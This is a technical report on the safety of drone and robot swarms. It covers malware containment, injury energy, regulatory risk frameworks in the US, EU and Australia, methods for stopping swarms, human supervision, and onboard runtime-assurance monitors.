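These models are better for comparing defences than for predicting an outbreak. The same paper found that the simplest epidemic model, which resembles the one above, described real self-propagating malware poorly. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) adds stages for exposed and vaccinated machines, but fits the resulting model to data on Windows malware, not vehicles. A small team whose members all run the same software could behave very differently.

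### What isolation does to the mission

A team can contain an outbreak and still fail its mission. In the earlier example, the search needed eight of its ten drones, so isolating three would end it. An average outbreak of five vehicles would be too large, even though it would die out. CONCORDIA notes that drones usually have too little battery for repairs during a mission, so sending replacements is more realistic. Replacements with the same weakness could also be compromised, so the team would first need to contain the attack or fix the software.

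Cutting links between vehicles keeps more of them working, but it weakens the defence against false reports. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if each member stops hearing up to k of its neighbours, the network's robustness falls by at most k. A 5-robust network can reach agreement even if each member has two malicious neighbours. If every member drops two links to slow the malware, the network may be only 3-robust, which guarantees agreement only when each member has at most one malicious neighbour.

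Losing some links also does more harm than losing others. If a team like SPOMP cut off its only drone, the ground robots could carry on, because the system does not require constant contact. But they would be using an old map, and without the drone to relay messages, two of them might visit the same place while another went unvisited. If the drone had been sending false data, they would also need to discard the data it had already sent, including the map they use to locate themselves.

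A vehicle isolated from the network is still in the air or on the road. If a drone's operator sent commands over the links that were cut, the operator can no longer tell it to land.

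## How a failing swarm harms people, and how much risk regulators accept

A drone that stops responding to its operator will eventually come down and may hit someone. Aviation regulators concentrate on how likely that is and how severe the injury would be, but a failing swarm can also harm people without touching them. This section draws on one investigated injury, official rules and some calculations with invented numbers.

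### Four kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impact or fire | A drone falls on a spectator | A recorded injury (Orlando); fire is a scenario |
| Obstruction | A stalled robot blocks a doorway during an evacuation | Scenario |
| Late or absent help | A grounded fleet fails to deliver a defibrillator | Scenario |
| Wrong information | Rescuers drive down a flooded road that a drone has marked clear | Scenario |

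The NTSB recorded no fire or explosion when a drone hit the child in Orlando. A crash could still plausibly start a fire, because drones carry lithium batteries and some display drones also carry fireworks.

The other kinds of harm would be harder to recognise than an injury from a falling drone, which leaves wreckage beside the person it injured. For example, if a casualty dies in a field that a drone wrongly marked as searched, investigators may never connect the death with the drone.

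Safety engineers may also give these harms a low rating. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, set target rates for the hazards of a search-and-rescue swarm that exists only on paper:

| Hazard | Severity | Target rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion |
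| Someone takes control of the swarm without authority | Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million |
| The command link fails | Major | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| The swarm misses the person it is looking for | Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 |

They rate a single crash as hazardous even over sparsely populated land, partly because a drone out of control could threaten the rest of the fleet, which is a sensible allowance for cascades. But they rate a missed casualty as "minor", and the targets allow one 10,000 times as often as a single crash. That rating may describe the effect on the aircraft, but the casualty could die.

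### How hard a falling drone can hit

The drones in the Orlando show weighed 2.18 pounds, or 0.99 kilograms. If one fell 30 metres from a hover without air resistance, it would hit the ground at about 24 metres per second with an energy of

0.99 × 9.81 × 30 ≈ 290 joules

Air resistance would reduce this. Sideways speed would add to it, by about 50 joules at 10 metres per second.

US rules divide drones that may fly over people into four categories. Categories 1 to 3 reflect the risk of injury to people on the ground, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that introduced them, *Operation of small unmanned aircraft systems over people* (2021). The requirements below come from *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The last column shows how far the Orlando drone would have to fall, without air resistance, to reach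 each energy.

| Category | Main requirement | Energy in joules | Equivalent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) | No limit | – |
| 2 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes by transferring 11 foot-pounds | 14.9 | 1.5 m |
| 3 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes by transferring 25 foot-pounds | 33.9 | 3.5 m |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | No fixed limit | – |

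After the 30-metre fall, the drone has nearly 20 times the energy in the Category 2 limit and nearly nine times that in the Category 3 limit. It would not necessarily fail either test, because the limits apply to the injury it causes, not the energy of its fall. A drone that strikes a shoulder and spins away keeps some of its energy. A frame that bends or breaks absorbs some, and spreads the blow over a longer time than a rigid object would. To pass either test, though, much of the drone's 290 joules would have to go somewhere other than into the person.

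Category 1 limits weight instead of impact energy, and bans exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. A 250-gram drone falling 30 metres could hit with up to 74 joules, more than either energy limit, although air resistance usually slows light objects more than heavy ones.

All these tests judge one aircraft at a time. Ten drones that each pass could still hit ten people, or hit one person twice.

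They cover only aircraft and are a poor guide for ground robots. A 50-kilogram robot at walking pace carries about 49 joules, more than the Category 3 figure, but it might only push an adult aside. If it pins that person against a wall, its motors can keep pressing after the impact. Contact limits for ground robots therefore need to cover force, pressure and duration as well as energy, and a force that is safe for an arm may be dangerous for a face.

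### Averages and rare disasters

A simple estimate of the harm from falling drones multiplies five numbers:

expected injuries = N × t × f × p × s

N is the number of drones and t is the length of the mission in hours. The failure rate f is the number of falls per drone per hour of flight. The chance that a falling drone lands where people are is p, and the chance that it then injures someone is s.

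Suppose 100 drones fly for half an hour. Each falls at a rate of 0.02 per hour, so it has about a 1% chance of falling during the mission. If p is 2% and s is 50%, the estimate is

100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

That is one injury per hundred missions. The numbers are invented and much too high for any mission a regulator would approve. Better maintenance reduces f, clearing the ground reduces p, and lighter drones reduce s. A misplaced fence, like the one in Orlando, can raise p for the whole fleet at once.

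The estimate leaves out whether failures happen together. In the table below, the average is always 0.01 injuries per mission, and each falling drone injures at most one person.

| How the drones fail | Missions with any injury | Average number injured in those missions |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| All at once, in 1% of missions, and land in scattered places | 1 in 160 | 1.6 |
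| All at once, in 1% of missions, and land either all among people (2% of the time) or all on empty ground | 1 in 5,000 | 50 |

A regulator who looked only at the average would treat these swarms as equally safe, but the last one could injure many people at once. A clean record would also be weak evidence against a rare event that brings down the whole swarm. The last swarm would have an 82% chance of completing 1,000 missions without hurting anyone, compared with about 1 in 20,000 if its drones failed independently.

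A cascade can also raise the average number of injuries. If each falling drone brings down another half the time, one initial failure leads to two falls on average, which doubles the expected injuries.

### What SORA measures

In Europe, operators usually show that a higher-risk drone flight is safe enough by using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the current edition, 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA chose to match crewed aviation.

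The core of the method works like this:

1. The operator finds the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its top speed and the densest population under the flight area and a surrounding buffer.
2. The operator can lower the class with measures such as flying when fewer people are about or fitting a parachute. A one-point reduction usually means cutting the risk by about 90%.
3. The operator finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft.
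4. A table combines the two into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.
5. The SAIL determines how much evidence the operator needs for 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as design, maintenance, training and human error.

The table below applies this to a drone less than a metre across, with a top speed of at most 25 metres per second, in air risk class b and with no measures to lower the ground risk.

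| Ground below | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled area without uninvolved people | 1 | II |
| Hillside with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre | 3 | II |
| City with 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre | 6 | V |
| Crowd with more than 50,000 people per square kilometre | 7 | VI |

Up to SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. SAIL IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and SAIL V and VI require a type certificate, the kind of approval that airliners need. An operator who can keep people out of the area therefore avoids most of the cost of proving that the drone meets the requirements.

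A team searching for casualties often can't keep people out of the area its drones fly over. It may still get a low SAIL on a quiet hillside, because the calculation uses population density. But the casualty is there, and rescuers will gather wherever the drones find something.

### What SORA leaves out for swarms

SORA's ground risk table does not take account of the number of drones, so a hundred drones start in the same risk class as one. A concession for drones of up to 250 grams applies only to a single aircraft. EASA intends SORA to cover one or several aircraft, and addresses the difference in number mainly through advice. When several drones fly relative to each other, as in a display, it recommends that operators examine common-mode failures and agree with the authority how to adapt the method. It leaves collisions between drones to a future edition, but expects operators to have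 a plan for keeping their own drones apart.

This leaves the operator and the authority to judge the two main ways a swarm can lose several members at once. A good authority may handle them well, but two authorities could reach different answers about the same swarm. The UK's version avoids this problem because the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* bars applicants from using the method for multiple simultaneous operations and requires them to ask the regulator about alternatives.

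The safety target is also an average. If each drone's flying time counts separately, a one-hour mission with 100 drones adds up to 100 flight hours. The swarm could then kill five people in one accident every 100,000 missions and still cause only half the deaths the target permits.

SORA counts only deaths among people not involved in the operation. Rescuers who have agreed to take part count as involved, and the operator has to protect them through its procedures. Security is outside SORA's scope, so it doesn't estimate the risk from an attacker taking control. It also leaves out harm caused by help arriving late, although an authority may consider other kinds of harm separately.

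### The United States

US rules normally allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time, so a pilot needs a waiver to fly a group. The FAA signed one in August 2026 for Sky Elements, the company that ran the Orlando show. That waiver, the *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), allows up to 18,825 drones at one site near Blue Ridge, Texas, for about five weeks.

The site must have two electronic fences. A drone that crosses the inner one returns or lands, and one that crosses the outer one switches off its motors. An area beyond the outer fence is closed to spectators. Its width depends on how far a drone could travel as it fell, allowing for its speed, a tailwind and a safety margin. The closed area must widen by at least 10 metres for every extra 100 feet of show height.

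Several terms address problems like those in the display accidents. The crew must make a final wind check within ten minutes of launch, and two certified pilots normally have to sign the checklist. Any change in the show's direction requires a new checklist. That rule might not have prevented the Orlando accident, because the crew had not noticed that the show had rotated. It is unclear which terms the FAA added after that accident.

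The certificate also requires the pilot to ensure that one drone's failure does not interfere with any other drone. Read literally, this rule could be broken even by a scripted fleet, since a falling drone may hit the one below. Compliance would be harder still for a self-organising swarm, because its drones are supposed to react to one another. An operator would probably have to persuade the FAA to allow a failure to have a limited effect on neighbouring drones instead of forbidding any effect.

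Every quarter, Sky Elements must report its number of shows, average fleet size, collisions between drones, injuries and drones that left the show through a failsafe. If the FAA published such figures for all operators, they would provide much of the information about failure rates that the accident reports lack.

The waiver covers only one operator at one place. Other approvals may be just as narrow. According to WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones*, the FAA later allowed Sky Elements to fly again at the Universal Orlando theme park, but only over its backlot. Dallas Innovates' *FAA waiver* (2026) reports that the industry has also begun writing its own voluntary standards through an alliance that Sky Elements backs.

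Part 108, a general rule for drones that fly out of their pilot's sight, was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). For deliveries and searches, such a rule would matter more than display waivers. The proposed version has five categories based on population density and bans flights over large open-air gatherings, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA would consider flights with multiple drones case by case, so swarms would still have no standard route to approval if the final rule keeps this approach.

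### The European Union

The EU has no rules specifically for swarms, according to *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*, published in *Drones*. National authorities decide whether to accept an operator's plan and its SORA. EU rules for U-space, the airspace with digital traffic services for drones, treat a swarm as a single coordinated operation. According to the same paper, neither SORA nor the U-space rules require drones to avoid each other automatically.

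This flexibility suits unusual missions, since a rescue service can propose safeguards that regulators did not anticipate. But approval in one country is weak evidence of how a swarm would behave over a different landscape or crowd. Examining common-mode failures is also only a recommendation in SORA, so how thoroughly an operator does it may depend on how strongly the authority insists.

### Australia

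Australia also limits each pilot to one drone unless the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) approves more. The company behind the Melbourne show had approval for up to 1,050 drones under one pilot, according to CASA's *Swarm Light show incident, Docklands, Vic 14 July 2023*, a government briefing from soon after the accident. The show used fewer than half that many, so the limits it exceeded did not include the number of drones.

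Ten months later, CASA published *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024), a non-binding guide for operators who want one pilot to control several remotely piloted aircraft. The timing alone does not show that the accident prompted it. CASA advises operators that a larger fleet makes a failure more likely, and generally expects them to fly over controlled ground with a buffer for falling drones. Before approving an operation, inspectors usually watch the crew at work, checking the failsafes, the geofence and the pilot's knowledge of the system, which was a weakness in Melbourne.

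CASA also accepts that ending the flight of every drone may sometimes be the only safe option. In the formula above, that turns one failure into N falls, so it is safe only if almost nobody is underneath. It works for a display over a closed harbour but would be a poor last resort for a swarm above rescuers or a crowd.

A month before the Sydney accident, CASA proposed changes to its rules for flying near people. CASA's *Proposed RPAS operations over or near people* (2026) includes routes to approval for drones unlikely to cause serious harm on impact, low flights not directly over people, and drones with parachutes. The *Summary of consultation on Proposed RPAS operations over or near people* (2026), from August, also covers proposals to let drones of 250 grams or less fly near people without CASA's approval and to allow for physical barriers.

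These proposals would mostly reduce p, the chance of hitting someone, or s, the chance of injuring them. They could make each falling drone much less dangerous, but they would not make a whole swarm less likely to fall at once. A parachute may even make a mass failure harder to contain, because drones that descend slowly can drift further in the wind.

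## Stopping a swarm safely, and what a human supervisor can do

A pilot can usually land a single faulty drone somewhere harmless, but an order to land sent to hundreds of drones can make them collide, drain their batteries while they wait, or bring them all down on people below. A safe state for a group is one that all its members can reach together, and stay in, without endangering anyone. Drones can't hover for long, so their safe state is normally on the ground.

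Most of the evidence on stopping large groups comes from scripted displays, and the evidence on people supervising swarms comes from a study with simulated robots.

### Four ways to stop

| Response | One drone | Hundreds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Gives the pilot time to think | Drains every battery; fails everywhere if the wind is too strong |
| Land on the spot | Safe if the ground below is clear | Needs clear ground under the whole group; upper drones may land on lower ones |
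| Return to base | Usually best if the drone can still navigate | Paths cross, and drones may have to queue |
| Cut power | Stops a drone that is flying away | Everything falls within seconds |

Hovering only postpones the decision about what to do next, because the batteries keep draining. The Melbourne drones could hover for about 26 minutes on a full battery, so a pilot who stopped a show early in the flight would have had plenty of time to decide. A search swarm near the end of its flight might have only a minute or two.

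Returning to base can be unsafe for a large group of drones. According to the ATSB, the Melbourne drones' return mode suited only single drones or small groups. The drones could not sense obstacles, so a return by the whole fleet would probably have caused several collisions. Even so, the operator's manual listed a return command to every drone as a possible response to emergencies such as a fire on the ground.

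Cutting power is the quickest way to stop a drone, but the drone keeps moving sideways as it falls if it was already doing so. In March 2025, one of 540 drones flying at Durham in England climbed out of its geofence to 196 metres, and its motors cut out automatically. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reports that it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the cleared area, which extended 60 metres past the flight area. Without air resistance, a fall from that height takes 6.3 seconds, long enough to travel 63 metres at a sideways speed of 10 metres per second.

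A power cut-off can also trigger by accident. In the same month, a single drone approaching a site beside a hospital in Coventry shut down in flight and crashed in woodland. The AAIB attributes the shutdown to a software bug combined with a safety pilot's controller left in the "disarm" position. In a swarm, one such switch might control every drone.

All four responses also interrupt the mission. If, hypothetically, ten drones are in the air and one carrying a defibrillator is two minutes from a patient, recalling all ten may be more dangerous than letting that one finish. A stop command should therefore allow exceptions, at least when the fault is unlikely to affect the drone that continues. Ground robots can stop without falling, but a hundred that stop in a corridor will block it.

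The three display accidents tested different choices:

- In Melbourne, the pilot told the fleet to hold position, but most of the drones lacked the power to do so in the wind and sank into the harbour.
- In Orlando, the pilot let the show continue because of the steps needed to pause it, the difficulty of recovering the drones and their set flight paths, and the NTSB reports that the remaining drones landed without further trouble.
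- In Sydney, according to the operator's statement in Bored Panda, the pilots stopped the fleet in the air, assessed it and then brought the unaffected drones home.

Nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. AAIB's *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2* (2023) describes an earlier display over Horse Guards Parade in London where continuing also seems to have worked. Two drones fell into the safety zone, and the rest completed the show and landed normally. Continuing is reasonable when a few drones have failed and the ground below is empty, but it is risky if the crew doesn't know why those drones failed.

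### When only some drones receive the command

A stop command can create a new hazard if it reaches only part of the swarm. The closest evidence comes from a start command. In August 2025, 17 of 700 drones at a test in Chelsea, London, missed the signal to begin, so the crew sent it again and those 17 flew their paths late. The AAIB reports that 16 drones collided and fell into the safety zone, and another ten returned to the start. At least nine of these 26 drones had received the first signal and started on time.

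If a hold command had failed to reach the same 17 drones, they would have kept flying among many stationary ones. In a self-organising swarm, those drones would also react to the ones that had stopped. A hovering drone that still broadcasts its position could hold back its neighbours, much as the e-pucks with failed motors did.

The operator in Chelsea planned to use a larger antenna and to start future shows with an automatic timer, which doesn't depend on a last-minute message. Designers can also keep stopping from depending on a message getting through, by making each drone hold unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. But then a burst of interference could stop the entire fleet, including any drone that somebody urgently needs.

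### Bringing hundreds of drones home

Drones can return more safely if they don't all use the same airspace. With altitude corridors, each group flies home at its own height and waits there until the groups below have landed. Drones at different heights can cross each other's paths without colliding. Those at the same height still need paths that don't cross, which is easiest if they keep their formation.

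AAIB's *Uvify Ifo* (2024) describes the nearest real example, a practice display near Bath in 2023. As the 638 drones returned, several flew out of formation. The pilot stopped the fleet and then resumed the return, but the same drones strayed again during the descent. The crew then landed the fleet in order of altitude because they were worried about the batteries. Three drones had broken arms and several had chipped propellers, but all of them stayed inside the geofence. The operator traced the problem to flat batteries in the controller, which someone had left on in storage.

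*Collision during swarming*, advice from the British safety-reporting charity CHIRP, calls this "in some respects a good news story", which seems fair. It recommends a landing area away from people and two fences like those in the FAA's waiver for Sky Elements, with the power cut-off 10 to 50 metres beyond the first fence. After Durham, the cleared space outside the second fence should also allow for a drone that climbs above the show's planned height.

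CHIRP also advises against landing over water where possible, but the Melbourne operator preferred waterways because they keep the public away. Waterways are probably safer for people nearby, as long as boats stay out, although the operator loses more drones.

Display fleets have another advantage, which is that each drone has its own place on the launch grid. A search swarm may have to land in a small clearing. If N drones land g at a time, and each group needs s seconds to land and get out of the way, the last group waits

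(N / g − 1) × s

If 100 drones land five at a time and each group takes 30 seconds, the last group waits nine and a half minutes before it can start landing. A supervisor who orders the return when the batteries have five minutes left is too late. The last drones need enough charge for the flight home, the queue and some margin for wind.

### Moving healthy drones out of the way

Altitude corridors don't protect a drone from another falling through its corridor. Park, Mok and Au (2026), in *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows*, propose a method for this problem. When several drones fail, the system predicts where they might go and moves healthy drones elsewhere until the danger has passed. It works like this:

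1. The system divides the airspace into small cubes and time into short steps.
2. For each failed drone, a neural network takes its movements just before the failure and generates many possible paths. If a tenth of these paths pass through a cube at a given time, the drone has a 10% chance of being there.
3. The system combines the chances for all the failed drones.
4. It marks as parking space the cubes that no predicted path enters before the incident ends.
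5. For each healthy drone in danger, it generates a random network of possible moves and picks the route to the parking space with the best chance of avoiding the failed drones.
6. It uses an existing collision-avoidance method to fit the routes together, so that the healthy drones don't hit each other.

Spare drones, which have been flying with their lights off, then take the missing drones' places, and the show resumes.

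As an invented example, suppose two failed drones have a 10% and a 20% chance of being in the same cube at the same time. The chance that at least one is there is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

A healthy drone that crosses this cube has a 72% chance of avoiding them. A detour through three cubes, each with a 5% risk, gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the algorithm takes the detour. (It adds up negative logarithms instead of multiplying, which lets it use a standard shortest-path method.)

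This multiplication treats the risk in each cube as independent. But a drone falling alongside the detour might pass through all three cubes or none of them, and the detour would then be 95% safe. The method can therefore exaggerate the danger of longer routes and may sometimes choose the wrong route.

Park and colleagues trained the neural network on simulated failures, using data from real drones to make the simulated ones behave realistically. A failed drone could drop, land or return to its launch site, and the network had to predict its path without being told which. The airspace contained no buildings or trees. The system also needs to be told immediately which drones have failed, but Park and colleagues note that the exact start of a failure is often hard to detect.

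According to the paper's abstract, experiments showed that the method can greatly increase robustness, and according to its summary, the method beat simpler strategies. But the paper doesn't describe those tests, name the strategies or give any result figures. The design is plausible, though there is no published measure of how many collisions it prevents.

It would also have to be fast. A drone that loses power takes about half a second to fall 1.5 metres, the smallest gap between drones in the Melbourne show, and four and a half seconds to fall 100 metres. Drones further down might get help in time, but the one directly underneath probably wouldn't. The paper doesn't say how long the computation takes.

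A large common-cause failure would be harder still, because the predicted paths of more failed drones cover more cubes and may leave nowhere to park. In Melbourne, even drones with somewhere to park would have had trouble staying there in the wind. The algorithm also scores only collisions with failed drones, so it doesn't account for people below the parking space.

Altitude corridors are simpler, and a crew can check them before take-off. They keep working drones apart during an orderly return, provided each drone's altitude estimate is accurate. The Durham drone's estimate wasn't, because vibration had corrupted it. A fleet could use both methods, moving aside first and then returning at separate altitudes, but nobody appears to have tested the combination.

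### A human in charge

It is tempting to think that a fleet is safe because someone is in charge of it. For that to be true, the person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before anybody gets hurt. Melbourne shows how differently these can go:

| Step | What happened in Melbourne |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The pilot saw drones out of place, both in the sky and on the screen |
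| Understanding | Neither crew member connected this with the wind |
| Deciding | The pilot first tried to stop the fleet 32 seconds after it set off for the show area |
| Acting | The first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any drones; the second worked five seconds later, but the drones lacked the power to obey |

A better display might have helped the pilot understand the situation, but the decision was also hard for other reasons. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, had told the pilot several times that conditions were suitable. The new chief executive had come to watch, and the company had never cancelled a show because of wind. The ATSB concluded that pressure and workload contributed to the decision to launch, and that the copilot's seniority may have influenced the pilot. A second person is less of a safeguard if the pilot finds it awkward to overrule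 them.

The number of drones also makes it harder for the pilot to respond. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, and that night there were up to ten. The emergency procedure called for the pilot to send each affected drone home, and to fly it back by hand if that failed. This is sensible for one drone but not workable for ten. Just reading 397 error messages at one per second would take more than six and a half minutes.

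Even a quick supervisor is too slow for some hazards. If someone needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, work out the cause and send a command, a swarm moving at 4 metres per second will travel 80 metres in that time. A drone falling from 100 metres hits the ground in about 5 seconds. A person can deal with worsening weather, low batteries or a crowd gathering below, but the vehicles themselves have to prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

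### Testing people with a simulated swarm

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people kept track of a swarm. Using a tablet, 31 participants helped 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots could search by themselves but couldn't detect certain danger zones, which disabled any robot that entered them. Participants received messages about these zones, marked them on a map and could swipe to push robots in a chosen direction.

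Each task lasted five minutes. Twice during each task, the researchers hid the screen and asked questions, 28 in all, about where things were, what was happening and what would happen next. Participants did three tasks with different kinds of danger zone, then repeated them. The table shows the median distance between the target and the centre of the surviving robots, so smaller numbers are better.

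| Danger zones | First attempt | Second attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared in random places | 7.8 m | 2.5 m | Better |
| Moved around | 2.4 m | 9.5 m | Worse |
| Spread, like a fire | 18.3 m | 11.9 m | No statistically significant change |

The abstract's claim that performance improved with practice holds for only one of the three kinds of danger. When the danger moved, participants did worse the second time and rated the demands on their attention slightly higher (a median of 12 instead of 11, on a scale from 3 to 21). A supervisor who copes well with one kind of emergency may therefore not cope well with another.

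People who answered more questions correctly tended to get the robots closer to the target. The correlation between correct answers and distance from the target was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Knowing where things were and predicting what would happen next were both more strongly related to distance than understanding the current situation, which had a correlation of only −0.32. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because the researchers focused on the second attempt partly for its more significant correlations. The figures also don't show that better awareness caused better results, since some people may be good at both.

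Participants' measured awareness had a correlation of −0.51 with their own ratings of it, so those who knew more tended to think they knew less. The paper discusses this result as if the correlation were positive, so either the sign or the interpretation is wrong. If the sign is right, a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are still in control. Self-ratings also had no significant relationship with performance.

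The study had no people in the danger zones and scored success by distance from the target, so it provides little evidence of how often a supervisor would prevent an injury. It also used only 20 robots, a small group compared with a display fleet.

### Alerts and displays

A clear map of where the vehicles are is the simplest feature and the one best supported by evidence. In the tablet study, participants who knew the positions of the robots and the target tended to do better, and in Melbourne a status window covered the map when the pilot needed it. Both cases suggest that a clear map helps, though neither proves that a better one would have changed the outcome.

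The evidence for a wind alarm comes from an accident investigation, not a trial. The ATSB argued that alerts help most when workload is high, and noted that crewed aircraft have stall warnings even though they also have an airspeed indicator. Damoda's view was that crews should watch the wind readout. That is a weak defence, because its software already showed a pop-up when a command failed to reach a drone, and the pilot had to acknowledge it before doing anything else. A wind that can bring down the whole fleet surely deserves an interruption as much as a failed command does, but the alarm shouldn't block the stop button.

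A supervisor would also benefit from one message about the group, such as "300 drones out of position, all downwind", instead of 300 separate ones. This follows from what went wrong in Melbourne, but none of these sources includes a test of it.

A group alarm is less likely to go off needlessly if it requires reports from several drones. Suppose each of 500 drones has a 0.1% chance per minute of briefly reporting that it is out of position when nothing is seriously wrong. An alarm triggered by a single report would go off in 39% of minutes, so it would almost certainly sound during a ten-minute show. An alarm that required five reports in the same minute would go off in about one minute in 6,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In a gale, many drones would report being out of position at the same time, and the alarm should then sound.

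### Limits set in advance

People who can't steer each vehicle can still decide beforehand when the group must stop. They have time to think, and nobody is waiting for the show to start. For a hillside search, they might agree on these rules (the numbers are only examples):

- No drone launches if the wind at search height has exceeded 80% of the limit in the last five minutes, counting gusts.
- The group holds if 5% of its drones are out of position, unless the wind is above the limit, in which case it lands in the nearest cleared area.
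- The return begins while the last drone in the queue still has enough battery to wait its turn.
- A drone carrying urgent medical supplies may finish its delivery if its own checks are normal.

Setting limits in advance is the best answer to the claim that nobody can control hundreds of drones, but a written limit does very little by itself. The Melbourne operator's plan set a wind limit of 7.9 metres per second and required a reading five minutes before the flight. The crew took their last reading 13 minutes before, and the checklist asked for regular readings only "if the pilot has capacity". That last reading was about 7.2 metres per second, which had been the limit until the company raised it five weeks before the flight. A crew member had also reported a one-second gust of 15 metres per second on the ground, and the crew needed a rule for whether such a gust counted.

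A simple automatic check could have kept the Melbourne drones from setting off across the harbour by holding the fleet in the launch area while the measured wind was above the limit. The drones would still have had to land in a strong wind near the crew and some guests, so the launch area would have needed to be empty of people. But they would have avoided the much stronger wind over the water, and the pilot would not have had to work out the cause or overrule the boss.

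## Onboard monitors that limit what each vehicle may do

Vehicles have to prevent imminent collisions themselves, because a human supervisor would react too slowly. One method, called runtime assurance, is to put a simple, trusted program between a vehicle's planning software and its motors. The program overrides any command that would break a safety limit and passes on the rest.

The method appeals to swarm designers because it is hard to prove how a group of interacting planners will behave. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the monitor does not become harder to verify as the planner becomes more complex. Engineers can also change the planner without repeating the verification.

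The evidence comes from a system on fighter jets, laboratory tests with a few robots, simulations, and a swarm design that exists only on paper.

### How a monitor overrides a planner

The simplest version repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes a command. It may be a neural network, a set of swarm rules or a human pilot, and nobody has to trust it.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle in the next moment.
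3. A switching condition tests whether a backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over and, for example, brakes.
5. The planner regains control once the vehicle is clear of danger.

It isn't enough to check that the vehicle hasn't hit anything yet. Suppose a ground robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and is 2 metres from a person. Its highest safe speed is

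√(2 × 1 × 2) = 2 metres per second

At 3 metres per second, the robot has not yet touched anyone but can no longer stop in time, so the monitor has to act before the robot reaches that state.

Designers usually have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The backup controller can therefore be complex too, because a vehicle whose new plan fails the check can keep following the last plan that passed.

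The vehicle must also be physically able to carry out the backup. Ground robots can stop and drones can hover, but the Melbourne drones lacked the power to hold position in the wind. Letting them drift downwind might have kept them in the air longer, but it could also have carried them out of the cleared area. A monitor that ignored wind when predicting their movements would have selected an unsuitable backup.

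### A rescue over Arizona

The best evidence that a monitor can save a life comes from a crewed aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot, the "untrusted planner" in this case, passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet dived from more than 5,000 metres to below 2,500 metres in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that its automatic ground-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than about 900 metres above the ground.

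The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere", because pilots would not accept a system that took control without good reason. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a manoeuvre would be too late.

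False activations could be worse in a swarm, because if a monitor makes one drone brake or swerve needlessly, its neighbours may have to react, which could start a cascade. But if the monitor waits until the last moment to intervene, those neighbours have less time to respond, so the 1.5-second margin may not suit a tightly packed group.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a backup controller can be abrupt, because the vehicle may go from full speed to full braking. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. The designer defines a quantity, h, that is positive when the vehicle is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A filter then permits only commands that keep h from falling too fast. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use this inequality:

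rate of change of h ≥ −γh³

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it is allowed to fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also shrinks to zero, so h can't become negative. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's command.

For two robots approaching each other, Wang and colleagues define h as

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − v

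Here d is the distance between the robots, D is the smallest distance allowed, and v is their closing speed. The robots can brake at a₁ and a₂. The square root gives the fastest closing speed from which they could still stop in time, so h measures how far v is below that speed.

Suppose two ground robots drive straight at each other, both at 1 metre per second. Each can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, they must stay at least 1 metre apart, and γ is 0.5. The table shows what the filter would require at three distances if the robots were still closing at 2 metres per second.

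| Distance apart | Fastest safe closing speed | h | Least combined braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 4 m/s | 2 | None |
| 5.5 m | 3 m/s | 1 | 0.17 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 0 | 1 m/s², the most they have |

The filter starts to slow the robots at about 5.8 metres. A simple switch could leave them at full speed until just over 3 metres, then make both brake as hard as they can.

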